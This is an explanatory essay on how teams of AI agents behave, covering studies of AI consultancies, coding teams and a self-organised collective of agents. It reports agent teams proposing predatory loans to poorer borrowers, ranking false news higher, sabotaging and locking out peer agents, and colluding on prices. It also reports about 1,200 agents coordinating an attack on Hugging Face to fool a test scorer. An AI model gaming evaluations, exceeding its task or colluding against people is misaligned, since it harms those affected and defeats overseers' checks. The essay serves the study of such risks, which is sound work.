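In another test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents also knew other facts that should have decided the choice in favour of the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models only 17% to 36% of the time, less often than if they had chosen at random.

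Human groups fail at these tasks in the same way. They mostly discuss what everyone already knows, and people who know something different keep quiet or give in once the others agree. The AI groups had all the information they needed, so nearly all their shortfall was process loss.

### More effective and less ethical

A team of AI agents can be capable and still behave badly. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that behave well alone also behave well in a team. Sohl-Dickstein, who proposed the hot mess hypothesis, was one of the researchers.

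For 10 of the 12 tasks, the researchers built an AI consultancy in which agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed each other about a client's problem, and one agent wrote the final proposal. For comparison, a single agent received the same request and a list of roles, and was told to imagine the discussion before writing its own proposal. Each problem was based on a real case in which a US federal agency had acted against wrongdoing.

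In one of them, a bank wants to make its loans 25% more profitable. The bank mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and members of certain minorities, who refinance their loans and pay late fees. A single agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target them and proposed helping customers manage their money better. A team of agents running on the same model proposed looking for customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000 and offering them loans that they would refinance after 18 months. The team also recommended paperwork to defend the plan to regulators.

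The other two tasks were programming jobs, which a project manager split among coding agents. One program recommended news articles, and the other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers built a conflict into each. False articles attracted more readers than true ones, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

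AI models graded the consultancy's proposals from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics grade measured how well a proposal followed principles adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document specifying how its models should behave. The programs were scored on results, such as the number of views and the share of false articles recommended.

With Opus 4.1, the organisations did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, a summary of the study, Shen, Zhu and colleagues give the bank as a striking example. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent averaged 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the organisation averaged 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

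Across the ten consultancy tasks, the gap in ethics scores was 2.92 points on the seven-point scale, partly because single agents refused more often and refusals averaged 6.86. When Shen and colleagues left out every refusal, the gap was still 2.27 points.

AI graders might have preferred a single agent's style to a team's, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which kind of system had written each one. They told the raters to judge what a proposal would do and to ignore reassuring language. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the organisations an average of 0.38 for ethics and the single agents 0.72. This gap was large, though somewhat smaller than the AI graders' gap of 0.42 to 0.85. The raters were not experts in ethics, and only one person rated each proposal, so we don't know how often two raters would have agreed.

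The business scores are harder to interpret. Graders were instructed to reward proposals that cut costs and raised revenue as much as possible, and to mark down any that switched to an easier or more ethical problem. An agent that refused to exploit poor borrowers was bound to get a low score. The findings that teams were "more effective" and "less ethical" therefore partly reflect the same choice to do what the client asked. The study is much better evidence that teams are more willing to follow a harmful request than that they are better at business.

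### How well-behaved agents make a badly behaved team

Shen and colleagues examined the agents' messages to see why the teams were no more ethical than single agents, even though a team has more members who could object.

The main reason was that most team members saw only part of the problem. An agent assigned to make the bank's financial projections did so without asking whom the loans would hurt. A single agent had to consider the whole request and almost always discussed its ethics. Similarly, single agents usually gave the news program fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while most teams relied on a language model's judgment alone.

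In one run, an agent wrote in the program's documentation that it should limit false news, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. As a result, 88% of the top 50 articles were false, compared with 20% for a single agent's program. The ranking looks more like a blunder than a decision to mislead readers, but it counted as a business success because it brought in 4.1 million views instead of 2.7 million. The episode fits Sohl-Dickstein's expectation that AI will cause harm through accidents more than through steady pursuit of a bad goal.

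Some agents noticed ethical problems and warned their colleagues by email. Others ignored the warnings and then stopped writing to the senders. The agents also tried to be helpful to each other, so they often added a caution to a harmful proposal instead of rejecting it.

These failures also occur in human organisations, such as the ferry company that ran the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. But people usually exclude an objector because they fear for their bonuses or careers. The agents had neither, which suggests that dividing up work can suppress objections even when nobody gains personally.

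### Remedies and newer models

The agents in the software team already reviewed each other's work, but this did little good. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. In one case, an agent planned to maximise false news and asked a colleague for approval. The colleague had written a more balanced method but approved the plan without mentioning the conflict. Each agent may have relied on the other to think about ethics, as bystanders at an accident may each assume that somebody else has called an ambulance.

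Reorganising the team didn't help much either. The researchers tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents, some with a strict hierarchy and others with none. The number of members with instructions to ignore ethics mattered more. Shen and colleagues suggest that future studies should test agents that monitor the others and rules that bind the whole organisation.

Using a better-trained model worked on some tasks. The table shows how the organisations' average scores differed from those of single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1:

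| | Opus 4.1: business | Opus 4.1: ethics | Opus 4.5: business | Opus 4.5: ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.5, the gaps between single agents and teams nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In the news task, both became more ethical, but the gap between them stayed the same. Wherever the ethical gap nearly disappeared, the business advantage did too, which again suggests that the two scores largely measured the same choice.

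Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps as large as those of Opus 4.1, but OpenAI's models did not. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team. With GPT-5-Mini, single agents often did better at business than teams because the team members failed to send emails in the right format. Teams of AI agents are therefore not always less ethical than single agents. The result depends on the model and the task, so developers have to test the team as well as the individual agent.

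Both Opus models date from 2025, and Anthropic has since released several more. Its newer tests don't repeat the comparison, but in one of them it gave agents conflicting instructions. It told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. Human groups also become more competitive when they fear the other side.

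The newest model in the test, Mythos 5, reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent shut the others out or reached no settlement. But greater ability also let agents use force sooner. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview often locked the other agents out before making peace.

### A collective that nobody planned

People designed the roles in all of these teams, but in July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI organised themselves. The company was testing how well its models could hack, using tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents ended up exchanging messages on a shared board.

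METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents sent over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

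The agents became surprisingly organised. One became a coordinator, divided the search for a way to cheat into several projects and sent out hundreds of assignments. Many agents passed work on to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents adopted signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other, but they still had conflicts. Some ran experiments that risked ruining their own tasks to learn something useful for the rest. Recruiters looked for agents running out of time and pressed them to volunteer.

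The collective came fairly close to meeting List's conditions for a group agent. The agents shared an understanding of how the scorer worked, kept the same goal while trying different methods, and could act together to pursue it. METR thinks they achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone.

But individual motives also explain much of this. A general way to cheat would have helped every agent that had an impossible task. Some agents that took risks for the others believed they had already ruined their own chances, and agents also tended to help their peers. In this respect they resembled List's villagers, who cooperate without the group becoming an agent itself.

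The agents were more like spontaneous strikers with capable organisers than like a trade union. The collective fell further short of Pettit's standard because nobody had the authority to speak for it. If OpenAI had offered to cancel the impossible tasks in return for an end to the attack, no agent could have accepted on behalf of the others. The collective also didn't outlast its organisers. Early on 12 July, many of the agents' runs ended at once, including those of every attack coordinator METR identified. The attack had also produced little that helped to fool the scorer, and activity soon fell sharply.

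The agents also wrongly concluded from a paper about the test that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. Much of their work was an attempt to get around this check, which OpenAI had never put in place. Agents that joined later did not correct the error, because they learned about the scorer largely from agents that already believed in the check.

Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the board for some hours before the attack soon joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but thought it would help the others. At least one agent refused because it considered the attack malicious. In a group of hundreds of human strangers, more would probably have refused or warned someone, if only because they could go to prison.

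The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that a group can lack its members' safety properties and have dangerous abilities that none of them has. Similarly, in the discursive dilemma, a group can reach inconsistent judgements even though each member's judgements are consistent. The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence that a group can have abilities its members lack. It is weaker evidence that safe agents become unsafe in a group, because many of these agents had started trying to cheat before they found anyone to cooperate with, whereas the single agents in the bank task refused to do harm.

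METR's account has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could cover and could remove confidential information from their report. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also couldn't tell how much the cooperation helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

### Copies of one model compared with a human staff

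A company's employees have different upbringings, training and interests, whereas copies of one model differ only in what they have read during their current work and in the software and tools around them. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their version of the project the same name. When agents had to write short stories on any subject, several chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

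Copies of an AI model share errors, so a vote among a hundred of them may be hardly more accurate than one copy's answer. A copy that reviews another copy's work is also likely to overlook the same things. In another experiment, agents had to share a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. They flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second, whereas in a human office somebody would probably have decided to wait. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

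Being alike doesn't guarantee that AI agents will cooperate, although Yudkowsky assumes it would for copies of a powerful AI. When Anthropic's agents played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, they all stopped cooperating at the same moment and all did worse as a result. But when they set prices as rival sellers, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a private channel, they still matched each other's public prices to the penny. These sellers colluded against people when it was profitable, although Marginal Revolution doubted that AI systems would. All of them came from one developer, so the experiment is weak evidence about systems from rival companies.

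A developer can make an exact copy of an agent, including everything it has learned, which helps an organisation. But the copies start to differ as soon as they read different documents. They then have to tell each other what they know, and most of the models tested did this badly when groups of them had to choose between job candidates.

AI agents work faster than people, so a team of them should work differently. People often spend weeks in meetings before they start a project, because doing the wrong work for a year would waste far more time. For an AI agent, explaining a task to a colleague takes about as much effort as doing it. Three agents could each build a different version of a program and compare the results in the time a human team would need to agree on a plan. But an agent that acts this quickly can do a lot of damage before a person notices.

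Human organisations also depend on people remembering who has misled them. An employee whom a colleague had sent the wrong way twice would probably stop asking that colleague. Anthropic tested whether its models could learn whom to distrust within a single task. An agent had to choose between routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could compare them to work out which scout to ignore. When that scout lied most often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, but the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.
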